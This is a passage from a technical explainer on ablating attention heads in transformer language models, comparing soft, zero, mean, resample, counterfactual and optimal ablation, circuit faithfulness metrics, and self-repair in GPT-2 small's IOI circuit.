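How much a mild factor changes depends on the head. If $r_i$ is the weighted sum of values, its slope at full strength is

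$$\frac{dr_i}{ds}\bigg|_{s=1} = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(e_{ij}-\bar e_i)\,v_j,$$

where $\bar e_i$ is the average score, weighted by attention. This is the covariance between scores and values. It is close to zero for a head that puts nearly all its attention on one token, and exactly zero for a head that attends evenly. With scores of 20, 0 and 0, a head still puts 99.99% of its attention on the first of the three tokens at $s = 0.5$, whereas the same factor on the values would halve its output. A head that already attends evenly doesn't change at any $s$, even if the model depends on it.

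### A three-token example

Suppose a head at "to" can attend to "Mary", "John" and "to", with attention scores of 3, 1 and 0. The value of "Mary" adds 10 units of support for "Mary", the value of "John" adds 10 units for "John", and the value of "to" adds nothing.

| Factor | Attention weights, factor on queries | Support for Mary and John, factor on queries | Support for Mary and John, factor on values |
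|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 | 8.4 and 1.1 | 8.4 and 1.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.77, 0.16, 0.07 | 7.7 and 1.6 | 6.8 and 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.63, 0.23, 0.14 | 6.3 and 2.3 | 4.2 and 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.39, 0.32, 0.29 | 3.9 and 3.2 | 0.8 and 0.1 |
| 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 3.3 and 3.3 | 0 and 0 |

The head's preference for "Mary" over "John" falls at a similar rate whether the factor is applied to the queries or the values. It starts at 7.3 and drops at $s = 0.5$ to 4.0 for the queries and 3.6 for the values. At $s = 0.1$ it is 0.7 for both. The head's direct contribution to the logit difference would therefore barely distinguish the two interventions, though other scores would give less similar numbers.

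The rest of the output is very different. Flattening triples the support for "John", from 1.1 to 3.3, and total support falls only from 9.6 to 6.7. A later component that responds to any name would still receive a strong signal, partly for the wrong name.

Training experiments also suggest that the placements aren't interchangeable. Qiu and colleagues trained 15-billion-parameter models with a learned gate at one of five places. The gate computes factors between 0 and 1 from the input. The researchers compared the models by perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which was 6.026 for the model without a gate.

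| Place of the gate | Parameters added (millions) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Head output, before the projection | 201 | 5.761 |
| Queries | 201 | 5.981 |
| Values | 25 | 5.820 |
| Keys | 25 | 6.016 |
| After the output projection | 100 | 6.017 |

With equal numbers of added parameters, gating the head output helped much more than gating the queries, and gating the values helped much more than gating the keys. These models learned to use their gates during training, so the results show where training with a gate is useful, but not how applying a factor would affect a model trained without gates.

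### Names for flattened attention

Uniform-attention ablation has several names, some of which also refer to other methods. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) makes a head's attention weights equal and calls this mean-ablation. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) sets a head's query and key matrices to zero and calls this "Zero-Ablation". Ignoring any bias terms, the head then attends evenly, and its values still reach the residual stream.

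Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, make the opposite substitution. They use the term "Undifferentiated Attention" but multiply the query, key, value and output matrices by a very small $\epsilon$. The head attends evenly, but the factors on the value and output matrices scale its output by $\epsilon^2$, which in practice is zero-ablation.

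### Redirecting a head to the first token

Many heads already write very little on some inputs because they attend mostly to the first token. Softmax weights have to sum to one, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to must still put its attention somewhere. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, found that in several models the first token's value vector is close to zero, and that setting it to exactly zero cost almost no performance. If $v_1$ is zero, the output is

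$$h_i = (1-A_{i1})\;W_O\sum_{j>1}\tilde A_{ij}v_j,$$

where $\tilde A_{ij}$ are the other weights, rescaled to sum to one. The term $1-A_{i1}$ is a scale factor that the head sets for itself on each input. In one layer of Qiu and colleagues' ungated model, heads put 83% of their attention on the first token on average, which would correspond to a factor of about 0.17.

Penzai's *KnockOutAttentionHeads*, a component of a software library for inspecting and editing neural networks, ablates heads in this way. It acts just after the softmax and uses a mask value $m$ for each head. At $m = 1$ the head keeps its weights, at $m = 0$ it attends only to the first token, and intermediate values mix the two:

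$$h_i' = m\,h_i + (1-m)\,W_O v_1.$$

This shrinks the head's output toward a baseline, with $s = m$ and $b = W_O v_1$. If $v_1$ is close to zero, it is almost the same as soft ablation. The first position can attend only to itself, so when every input begins with the same marker token, the baseline is the same on every input and $m = 0$ is a total ablation.

The method depends on the first token being a harmless place to attend to. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) supports this by reporting that heads add little to the residual stream when they attend mainly to that token. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated single heads in three models, including Llama-3.1-8B, and measured the models' accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. In deeper layers, ablating the heads that attended most to the first token tended to affect accuracy least.

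*BOS Summary* (2026) cites a recent analysis in which the first token carries structured, global information that affects the output. Penzai's documentation also warns that redirecting attention to the first token may work less well for heads that never attend to it.

Redirection may be a poor choice for some newer models too. Qiu and colleagues' gate cut the average share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. A model trained with this gate may be less likely to keep the first token's value near zero, so redirecting a head's attention there could insert content. A single factor also can't replace the gate, which has a separate factor for each entry of the head's vector. Kim, Shin and Park (2026) found in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* that the gate weakens patterns linked to heavily attended tokens more than other patterns, and that averaging its factors into one removes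 most of this selectivity.

GPT-OSS, an open-weight OpenAI model, has an extra learned term $c$ in its softmax, so it doesn't need to put spare attention on the first token. Flattening the attention by setting all scores to zero gives each of $i$ visible tokens a weight of $1/(i+e^c)$. The result is an average multiplied by $i/(i+e^c)$, which combines both kinds of scaling.

Flattening can strengthen a head that normally attends to the first token, because the head can no longer keep its output small by putting most of its weight there. With 100 visible tokens, equal weights leave 1% on the first one, so a head whose built-in factor was 0.17 now has a factor of 0.99. Its output may still be small if the values point in different directions and cancel.

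### Two placements compared on refusals

Zhou and colleagues compared the two placements on chat models trained to refuse harmful requests. Applying a near-zero factor to the queries or keys identified largely different heads as important for refusals than applying it to the values. On one model, scaling the queries or keys, which flattens the attention weights, had a much larger effect than scaling the values. On a second model, the difference was smaller, and neither placement consistently had the larger effect.

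They conclude that these heads matter more for the crucial information they extract than for the size of their output. But a near-zero factor on the values also removes whatever the head extracted. If losing that information explained the whole effect, the two placements should do similar damage.

For a single head, the interventions differ only in that flattening leaves the average $W_O\frac{1}{i}\sum_j v_j$ in the residual stream. The extra effect of flattening on the first model must come from such averages and how later layers respond to them. Later layers may respond to an average as if it were a real signal, a form of damage known as spoofing. Heads that normally write little would be especially likely to cause it.

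Zhou and colleagues suggest that scaling the values has a weak effect because of redundancy, since other parts of the model may supply what the head no longer does. This explanation is compatible with the rival reading, because a redundant component can replace a missing contribution without canceling a misleading one.

Lost extraction could still be the main cause. Scaling the values to near zero also removes the constant part of the head's output. If losing that part made refusals more likely, it would hide the effect of the lost information. Mean-ablation would help test this because it keeps the constant part. Without such a test, the larger effect of flattening is weak evidence that lost extraction is the main cause.

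Flattening doesn't remove all of the information either. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) studied small transformers trained to judge strings of parentheses. Flattening every head lowered accuracy on familiar kinds of strings by an average of only 0.6%. Averaging over the string is enough for part of this task, because if an opening parenthesis has the value +1 and a closing one −1, the average is zero exactly when the two counts match.

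On unfamiliar strings, which had matching counts but the wrong order, flattening attention greatly lowered accuracy in models with one type of head and greatly raised it in models with another. Flattening one head at a time gave the same pattern with smaller effects, as did replacing the attention weights with their average over the dataset. Uniform-attention ablation tests whether a head's choice of tokens matters, so a head can be necessary even if flattening its attention does no harm.

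### After the output projection

A factor can also come too late. GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer and a residual stream 768 numbers wide, so each head's vector before the output projection has 64 entries. The layer's output also has 768 entries, and it is easy to mistake a block of 64 for one head. But the projection has already mixed the heads:

$$o = \sum_{h=1}^{12} W_O^{(h)} r^{(h)}.$$

All 12 heads can contribute to every entry of $o$. Zeroing a block of 64 entries removes those entries from every head's output and leaves the intended head's other 704 entries unchanged. Huang found this error in an existing program.

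The same error would also invalidate soft ablation, because multiplying a block of $o$ by a factor does not scale just one head. Suppose a layer has two heads and two output entries, and the heads write $(4, 2)$ and $(1, 3)$, which sum to $(5, 5)$. Halving the first head's output changes the sum to $(3, 4)$. Halving the first entry of the sum instead gives $(2.5, 5)$, which leaves the first head's second entry unchanged and halves the second head's first entry.

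Varying $s$ wouldn't expose the mistake. Both versions leave the model unchanged at $s = 1$, and in both, the change to the layer's output grows in proportion to $1-s$ as $s$ falls, so the faulty code can produce a smooth, plausible curve. Removing every head wouldn't expose it either. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* removes heads in several orders and checks that all the curves meet once no heads are left, but curves from the faulty version would meet too. Huang's more direct tests confirm that the intervention changes only the requested head's slice of the projection's input, and that removing the intervention restores the original output.

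On the word-copying task in GPT-2 small, the two versions' effects were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057) and differed by 0.067 nats per head on average. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the correlation was 0.001, and the two versions' top five heads again had no overlap.

Huang also compared the five heads chosen by the correct version with other heads from the same layers. This is a stricter control than random sets of heads from the whole model. Four of the five chosen heads are in the first two layers, where an ablation can disturb everything downstream, so the random sets may be too easy a comparison.

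| Heads ablated one at a time | Average loss in log-probability on held-out examples (nats) |
|---|---|
| The five selected heads | 0.412 |
| Random sets of five | 0.029 |
| Sets matched by layer | 0.051 |

None of the 1,000 sets in either control matched the selected heads (p = 0.001 for each). The ranking of all 144 heads was also very stable between the two halves of the data (rank correlation 0.974).

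The evidence that these heads matter specifically for copying is much weaker, because their larger effect on copying than on addition could plausibly be due to chance. This result depends on the model, since the heads selected in DistilGPT2 showed a gap of 0.492 nats between the two tasks (p = 0.001).

These controls can't replace a check of the code. A block of mixed entries could also have a large, repeatable effect that exceeds those of other blocks, and someone using the faulty version would then wrongly attribute that effect to a head.

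## Comparing replacement values on a known circuit

To compare ablation methods, researchers need a circuit whose heads they already roughly understand, and the IOI circuit is the usual choice. Wang and colleagues sorted its heads into seven classes by function, using other evidence as well as ablation. The task's templates also make it easy to write matched sentences with different names.

Wang and colleagues used mean-ablation to test the circuit, so reproducing their list of heads may only show that a method gives similar results to mean-ablation. Instead of scoring methods against the list, Li and Janson ablate every head and MLP in GPT-2 small on the IOI task in six ways and compare the resulting losses.

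### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson ask how well the model could have done on the task without the component. They argue that an ablation lowers performance through deletion, which removes information that later layers would have used, and through spoofing, which inserts misleading information. In their view, only deletion is relevant to their question.

Resample-ablation of a name-mover head can both delete "Mary" and push the prediction toward "Alice", as if the input were the other sentence. A replacement can also conflict with what the remaining heads write. Later layers then receive a combination that never occurred in training, so they may not respond sensibly to it.

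An example from Li and Janson separates the two effects. A model has two equally likely inputs with different right answers, and its prediction depends entirely on one component. Their loss is the KL divergence, which measures how far the ablated model's probabilities $q$ are from the intact model's probabilities $p$:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

If the intact model always gives the correct answer a probability of 100%, a model that has lost only the component's information should give each answer a probability of 50%, for a loss of $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. Inserting the component's value from the other input makes the model give the wrong answer a probability of 100%, so the loss is infinite.

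The effect is still large if the intact model assigns only 99% probability to its answer. The loss is then 0.64 nats for an even split and 4.50 for the swapped value. Resample-ablation draws the right input half the time, so its average loss is 2.25 nats, three and a half times that of the even split, even though both remove exactly the same amount of information.

### The constant with the lowest loss

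Optimal ablation is meant to keep spoofing as low as possible. Write $M(x)$ for the intact model's prediction and $M(x,a)$ for its prediction when the component's output is $a$. The average loss from inserting the constant $a$ is

$$g(a) = \mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathcal{L}(M(X,a),\,M(X))\big],$$

and optimal ablation uses the constant $a^*$ that minimizes $g$. Its loss gap is $\Delta_{\text{opt}} = g(a^*)$.

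The proof that no total ablation has a lower gap is short. A total ablation inserts some value $A$, possibly random, that is independent of the input $X$. Its gap is an average over both. Holding $A$ fixed at a value $a$ doesn't change the distribution of $X$, because the two are independent, so the average loss over inputs is just $g(a)$. Averaging over $A$ then gives

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_A\big[g(A)\big] \;\ge\; \min_a g(a) = \Delta_{\text{opt}}.$$

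Li and Janson also conclude that any loss a method causes beyond $\Delta_{\text{opt}}$ must come from spoofing. All total ablations delete everything the component conveys about the input, so deletion can't explain a difference between their gaps.

The optimal gap can still contain some spoofing. In the two-input example, the model can split evenly between the answers only if some value of the component produces that split. If every value makes the model 99% sure of one answer or the other, the best constant is right half the time and gives a gap of 2.25 nats, the same as resampling. Li and Janson acknowledge this limit for components that normally carry strong, exact information.

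They also acknowledge that an optimized constant might activate a mechanism the model doesn't normally use for the task. They think this is unlikely on complex tasks because spare mechanisms would waste the model's capacity, but GPT-2 small does have backup heads for IOI.

### Six methods on 156 components

The comparison replaces the outputs of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and 12 MLPs, one component at a time. Li and Janson found the optimized constants by gradient descent, with a separate constant for each position up to the length of the shortest prompt. They optimized the heads' constants before the output projection, so each replacement stays within the directions the head can write to.

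Counterfactual ablation replaces the names in the sentence with random, distinct names and keeps the other words. Li and Janson compare other methods against it because they consider it the best earlier measure of deletion, at least on tasks where matched sentences exist. "Counterfactual mean" is the average over these altered sentences.

| Method | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Average loss gap | Optimal gap as a share of this method's gap (median) |
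|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 0.0584 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 0.0405 | 33.0% |
| Resample | 0.828 | 0.0559 | 17.7% |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.833 | 0.0412 | 31.7% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 0.0035 | 100% |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 0.0296 | 88.9% |

The 11.1% means that for half of the components, the optimal gap was at most about a ninth of the zero-ablation gap. A better constant would therefore typically have avoided most of the loss from zero-ablation, and about two thirds of the loss from mean-ablation. If the mean were the best constant, the optimal gap would equal the mean-ablation gap.

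The proof guarantees that optimal ablation has the smallest gap of the total ablation methods, so only the size of the difference is new information. The true difference may be even greater, because an imperfect search for the constant would make the gap for optimal ablation look too large.

The shares are medians over all 156 components, and at least 118 of the 144 heads aren't in the IOI circuit. The typical component therefore probably matters little to the task, and the shares could be quite different for the name movers. Dividing one median by another also doesn't show, for example, how much larger the zero gap is than the mean gap for a typical component.

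The average gaps give more weight to components with large effects. Optimal ablation's average gap is about a seventeenth of zero-ablation's and a twelfth of mean-ablation's. It is less than an eighth of counterfactual ablation's, but the two methods have similar gaps for the median component, so a few components must have far larger gaps under counterfactual ablation. Since counterfactual ablation leaves part of the information in place, its larger gaps suggest that the substituted names add misleading information.

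Resample-ablation's average gap is 38% higher than mean-ablation's. One reason is that a random draw is usually farther from the original output than the mean is. If $V$ is again the average squared length of the varying part of the output, the average squared distance from the original output is $V$ for the mean and $2V$ for a random draw, because the drawn output varies as well as the original. The two methods still rank the components about equally well by the counterfactual standard.

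The proof guarantees nothing about rank correlation, which compares only the order of the components, so optimal ablation's 0.907 is better evidence for the method than its small gap. But the correlation is evidence only if counterfactual ablation is a good standard. Counterfactual ablation changes the names, so it mostly tests whether a component carries information about them. Zero-ablation also removes whatever the component contributes to grammar or to predicting that a name comes next, so its correlation may be low partly because it measures these contributions too.

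The ablation methods agreed more in a smaller comparison. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) tracked the effects of zero-, mean- and resample-ablation while training a two-layer model without MLPs. All three methods identified the heads that attend to the previous token. A head that attends to the current token stood out most clearly under resample-ablation.

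### Soft ablation in this scheme

Li and Janson didn't include soft ablation in the comparison, so where it would rank in the table is unknown. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) also leaves it out of its list of the most used techniques, which are zero-ablation, mean-ablation and replacement with a value from another input.

The proof doesn't cover soft ablation either, because soft ablation removes only part of the head's output. The proof holds the inserted value fixed, but fixing $s\,h(X)$ also narrows down which input the model received, so the average loss over the remaining inputs is no longer $g(a)$.

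Soft ablation adds no other input's content, so it mostly avoids spoofing if the direction of a head's output carries the information, as it seems to for name movers. But some heads may convey information by the strength of their output, and soft ablation can spoof these. In the earlier threshold example, a head writes 5 on half the inputs and 3 on the rest. With $s = 0.6$, the 5 becomes a 3, which later layers can't distinguish from the head's normal output on the other inputs. They would process one kind of input as if it were the other, which is spoofing in Li and Janson's sense.

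The excess over $\Delta_{\text{opt}}$ therefore doesn't measure spoofing under soft ablation. Incomplete deletion lowers the gap and spoofing raises it, and a single loss value can't separate the two effects. A direct test would compute the gaps for the same 156 components at several values of $s$ and compare each ranking with the counterfactual one.

### Circuit size under zero- and mean-ablation

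The choice of replacement also changes how much of a model seems necessary for a task. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) used ablation to prune GPT-2 small to the components needed for a single task. Their program starts at the last layer and ablates one component at a time. If this raises the KL divergence from the original predictions by less than a threshold, the program deletes the component permanently, keeping only its average output under mean-ablation.

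One task was to complete three-letter acronyms, such as "CEO" after "The Chief Executive Officer (". With zero-ablation, the program could remove at most about 20% of the parameters, not counting the embedding matrices, before accuracy collapsed. With mean-ablation, it removed 33% and kept 100% accuracy, leaving only two heads and all the MLPs. When it could also delete MLPs, it removed 66% and kept 83.6% accuracy with three heads and six MLPs.

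Mean-ablation also gave smaller models on IOI at the same threshold. Deleting only heads made the model 28.7% smaller on average with 100% accuracy, and deleting MLPs as well made it 72.3% smaller with 96.5% accuracy. These figures come from one sentence template, where many features of the input never change, so a stored average can replace more of what the heads do.

Zero-ablation probably produces larger circuits because it also removes useful constants. In earlier work on acronyms, García-Carrasco and colleagues found that heads outside the main circuit pass along information about token positions. That information is the same for every prompt in a fixed template, so mean-ablation preserves it while zero-ablation removes it. They describe zero-ablation as too aggressive, but it could equally be called more complete, since the circuits it finds include supporting heads that the task depends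 on. The two-head model works only because it also contains the average outputs of the other 142 heads.

The program's choice of heads also differed from the manual choice. On IOI with mean-ablation, the models with all their MLPs kept 57.4% of the heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit and 6.0% of the others. A head can be important to the full task even if its average output can replace it on one template.

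Accuracy can make a damaged model look good. In a third task, the model must complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. When the program used zero-ablation and could delete MLPs, accuracy jumped to 100% after the program had removed about half the parameters. The damaged model probably always answered "99", which is always right on this task, even though its predictions were far from the original model's.

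### How faithful a circuit appears

Researchers often test a circuit by ablating everything outside it. If the circuit explains the model's behavior on the task, the score should hardly change. For IOI, the usual measure of this faithfulness is the share of the logit difference that remains:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{logit difference with everything else ablated}}{\text{logit difference of the full model}}\times 100\%.$$

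Wang and colleagues obtained a faithfulness score of 87%. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with small changes and got very different scores. Faithfulness fell when they replaced mean-ablation with resample-ablation. It also fell when they ablated the other components but left the circuit's heads intact at every token position, instead of only at their assigned positions.

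Another change, ablating connections instead of whole components, raised the scores. A connection, or edge, runs from one component's output to one later component's input, so ablating it doesn't affect the other components that receive that output. The version with edges and assigned positions best matches Wang and colleagues' description of the circuit. Its median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favored the right name more strongly than the full model did.

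The score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged across sentences before or after computing the circuit's percentage of the full model's. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two sentences and the circuit has 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 divided by 2.5, or 100%. Computing the percentages first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues found substantially higher scores with the other order. Scores also varied greatly between sentences, and were higher when the repeated name came first.

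Nobody knows for certain which circuit a real language model uses, so Miller and colleagues also used tiny transformers made with Tracr, a program that compiles written code into a network's weights. One computes, at each position, the share of characters so far that are "x". The connection from the input to its working attention head supplies only the characters' positions. Resample-ablation replaces these with the same positions from another string, so the connection appears unnecessary, whereas zero-ablation removes them and makes it appear essential.

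Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to make mistakes on two such models. The methods used resample-ablation, but the answer key contained the connections needed under zero-ablation. When Miller and colleagues used an answer key based on resample-ablation and had all three methods score connections, the methods recovered it perfectly.

They conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Zero-ablation suits finding a circuit that includes the decision to output a name, and mean-ablation suits finding the circuit that chooses between names once the model expects one. This conflicts with Li and Janson's view that one ablation measures importance best. If a head's constant contribution helps the model expect a name, Li and Janson would count the loss from removing that constant as spoofing, while someone studying the whole prediction would count it as part of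 the head's job.

In Li and Janson's circuit experiments, the loss depended heavily on the replacement value. Each circuit keeps some of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections and ablates the rest. For circuits that kept 1,000 connections, the loss under optimal ablation was 32% lower than under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean-ablation and 88% lower than under resample-ablation.

The ablation method also affected how Wang and colleagues' manually chosen circuit compared with circuits found by search. Under the other three methods, a search found smaller circuits with 84–85% lower loss than the manual circuit. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% lower loss. Li and Janson take this as evidence for optimal ablation, because people who had studied the heads closely chose the manual circuit. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the manual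 circuit is nearly right.

### Values the model never produces

A common objection to zero-ablation is that a head's output may never be zero in normal use. Setting it to zero would then give later layers an input unlike those they were trained on, and the measured loss may come from how they process that input.

One reply is that many heads write very little on a given input, so zero is close to their normal output. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, tested this on 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. For each input, they selected heads by one of 12 measures of inactivity, zeroed them together and recorded accuracy on MMLU. On average, they could zero 12.2% of the heads and keep accuracy within 1% of the original. The share ranged from 5.8% in one Qwen model to 20.6% in one OLMo model.

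The best general measure was the average length of a head's output relative to that of the other heads in its layer. Selecting heads by how much they attend to the first token found only 4.6% on average, so high attention to that token is an unreliable sign that a head writes nothing.

This evidence supports the reply for a minority of heads. Even these "inactive" heads can have outputs well above zero. To classify 15% of the heads in one OLMo model as inactive, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had to set the cutoff at about 46% of a layer's average output length. Which heads are inactive also changes with the input, so a head that is safe to zero on one question may be essential on another.

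The objection is also imprecise. Li and Janson point out that a network's components are almost completely determined by one another, so nearly any replacement creates a combination of values that no input would produce. The more useful test is whether later layers respond differently. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between harmless and harmful changes. If a later matrix $W$ is applied to the altered output $h+v$, and the unnatural part $v$ satisfies $Wv = 0$, then $W(h+v) = Wh$ and the change is harmless to that computation. A change is harmful if it activates a pathway that is normally inactive, and the result may then seem to confirm the researcher's hypothesis for the wrong reason.

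Researchers can check how unusual an altered state is by comparing it with the original. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compared the residual stream of Gemma 3, a Google model, before and after several interventions. The directions stayed nearly the same (cosine similarity above 0.99), and the lengths were between 0.91 and 1.10 times the originals, similar to the normal variation between inputs. For soft ablation, this check has to use the residual stream because shrinking a head's output doesn't change its direction. The output's cosine similarity with the original is always 1, even if later layers have never received an output of that size.

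Another approach is to train a model with dropout, which randomly sets activations to zero during training, so that the model learns to treat zero as neutral. But Li and Janson note that this produces a different model, and that dropout encourages it to spread the same work over many components. Zero-ablation then measures deletion more accurately, but individual components are less informative to study.

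A change can also do damage because of its size, regardless of the content it removes. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested this with mean-ablation in image classifiers. Replacing an output $x$ with its mean $\mu$ is the same as adding $\mu - x$. Their control adds the same numbers in shuffled order, which keeps the size of the change but not its relation to the content. If both changes do equal damage, there is no reason to attribute the damage to lost content.

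In MambaVision, which combines attention with another type of layer, real mean-ablation and its control gave almost equal results. For the smallest version, the average difference per block was between −0.044 and +0.016 percentage points of accuracy. In DeiT-Small, a standard vision transformer, real mean-ablation was worse than its control by up to 4.2 points, so content clearly mattered. The DeiT-Small result is more relevant to attention heads, although Kousar and Zia ablated whole attention layers, not single heads. The same control would work for soft ablation, by shuffling the change $-(1-s)h$.

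### What the average is taken over

Mean-ablation avoids the arbitrary choice of zero but requires choosing a reference distribution. For example, ablating the head will seem to do more damage with an average over ordinary web text than with one over IOI sentences, because the web-text average mostly loses the expectation of a name.

On IOI, the choice of sentences to average over in mean-ablation matters much less than some of the other choices. Li and Janson tested one version that averages over normal IOI sentences and another that averages over sentences with random, distinct names. The average gaps were 0.0405 and 0.0412, and the two versions had nearly the same rank correlation with counterfactual ablation. These figures summarize results across single components, so they could hide differences for the few heads that detect repeated names.

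The number of sentences had a clearer effect when Miller and colleagues ablated everything outside the circuit. Faithfulness rose steadily as they averaged over more sentences. Wang and colleagues had used about seven sentences per template, so each average probably still contained traces of particular names. These traces could add up across more than a hundred ablated heads.

Wang and colleagues averaged within each template, whereas Li and Janson averaged over all the templates at each position. The ninth token may be a verb in one template and a name in another, so an average across templates can mix outputs that serve different purposes. Li and Janson also had to pool the later positions, because only the longest sentences reach the last ones and a separate average there would have revealed which sentence the model was processing.

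Resampling has the same problem, more severely. It did relatively little damage on the task of completing a later year, where all the sentences share one template, and relatively more on IOI, where a replacement can come from a sentence with different words at nearly every position. Counterfactual ablation avoids this by matching the sentences, but some tasks don't allow a match. For example, adding "not" to "Paris is a city in the country of" shifts every later word by one position.

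The average may also be a vector that the head never writes. A head that writes 5 or 3 has a mean of 4, and a later part of the network could respond to 4 alone. Three units are enough:

$$\max(0,h-3) - 2\max(0,h-4) + \max(0,h-5).$$

This sum is 0 when $h$ is 3 or 5, and 1 when $h$ is 4. Mean-ablation would therefore activate something that no real input activates. Zero is the safer replacement in this case because the sum is also 0 when $h$ is 0.

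A related problem arises with heads that are active only on some inputs. Suppose a head outputs 0 on 90% of inputs and 10 on the rest. Its mean is 1, so mean-ablation makes it output 1 everywhere. The mean is slightly closer to the true outputs than zero is in average squared distance (9 compared with 10), but zero-ablation leaves the output unchanged on 90% of inputs, while mean-ablation changes it on all of them. Soft ablation also leaves the output at 0 on those 90% and shrinks it only where the head is active.

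## How later layers compensate for a weakened head

Later layers often offset part of the damage from ablating a head, so the score falls by less than the head had contributed. Researchers call this self-repair. It occurs under both soft and total ablation, and in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit it offsets about nine tenths of what the main name-mover heads contribute.

### Direct, indirect and total effect

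McGrath and colleagues separate three effects of an ablation. The total effect is the change in the score when the later components can change in response, which is what an ordinary ablation measures. The direct effect is the change when every other component keeps its original output. The indirect effect is the change when the head keeps its original output but the later components have the outputs they would have had after the ablation.

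The direct effect is easy to compute because the final logits come from a sum of component outputs. Let $w$ be the direction in the residual stream that raises "Mary" relative to "John". If the divisor in the final normalization stays fixed, a head with output $h$ contributes $w\cdot h$ to the logit difference. Replacing $h$ with $h'$ changes the outputs $c_k$ of later components to $c_k'$, and the total effect is

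$$\Delta = \underbrace{w\cdot(h'-h)}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{\sum_k w\cdot(c_k'-c_k)}_{\text{indirect}}.$$

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the total effect of ablating a head minus the direct effect. In their example, a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, so the self-repair is 0.3. If the normalization's divisor is held fixed, self-repair equals the indirect effect. Rushing and Nanda let the divisor change, so their measure also includes any rescaling by the normalization.

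The indirect effect can also make the damage worse. Early layers in McGrath and colleagues' model had large total effects and almost no direct effect, because later layers depended on their output. Rushing and Nanda call such losses breakage rather than negative self-repair. The measure is therefore most useful for late heads, which contribute much of their effect directly to the prediction.

Soft ablation multiplies a head's output $h$ by a factor $s$, which changes the head's direct contribution to the score, $w\cdot h$, by $-(1-s)\,w\cdot h$. Halving the output of a head that contributes 0.5 should therefore lower the score by 0.25. If the score falls by only 0.1, later layers have compensated for the other 0.15.

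### From whole layers to single heads

Wang and colleagues found the first clear case of this compensation in the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit. When they removed the name mover heads, other heads that had contributed little began to copy the right name. They suspected this came from training with dropout, which encourages redundancy.

McGrath and colleagues showed that compensation does not require dropout. They ablated whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, using 1,209 factual prompts, and still found compensation, which they named the Hydra effect. In their examples, ablating one attention layer greatly increased the contribution of a later one, while the other attention layers hardly changed.

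The late MLPs responded too. They normally lower the logit of the model's preferred token, an effect McGrath and colleagues call erasure, but they lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The compensation was also close to proportional to the ablated layer's direct effect. At layer 23 of 32, that effect explained 92% of the variance in the compensation, and almost all of the compensation came from the MLPs.

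An ordinary ablation can't distinguish erasure from backup when both leave the score unchanged, but the two have different implications for a head's importance. Suppose a component writes $x$ and a later one cancels whatever the first writes, in this case by writing $-x$. The sum is zero whether or not the first component works, so its contribution never reached the output. If the later component instead writes $x$ only when it is missing, the first component did produce the output in the intact model.

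Rushing and Nanda extended the evidence to single heads and general text. They ablated heads in models from several families, using a million tokens for most of them, and looked at the 2% of tokens where each head had its highest direct effect. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens, the right answer's logit rose after the ablation. For some heads, the direct effect had no clear relation to the loss.

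Rushing and Nanda identified two mechanisms for this compensation. The first is the final normalization, which amplifies the remaining contributions when an ablation reduces the norm of the residual stream. For one head in Pythia-160M, the normalization divisor shrank on 90.66% of the selected tokens under resample-ablation, 98.75% under mean-ablation and 100% under zero-ablation. Across many layers and models, this rescaling made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. That figure is rough because some tokens gave extreme ratios and they capped each ratio between 0 and 100%.

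The second mechanism is a small set of erasure neurons in the MLPs. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, the most active repairing neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. Different neurons did this on different prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten repairing neurons on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

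These mechanisms don't explain why backup heads exist. Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads can do the same job, and that the first one to do it also writes a signal that the job is done. Without that signal, a later head does it. They found that backup heads in GPT-2 small begin to copy names when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read, which supports this explanation. They also note that heads that attend to the previous token don't seem to have backups, which is evidence against a general rule.

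### How much the IOI circuit hides

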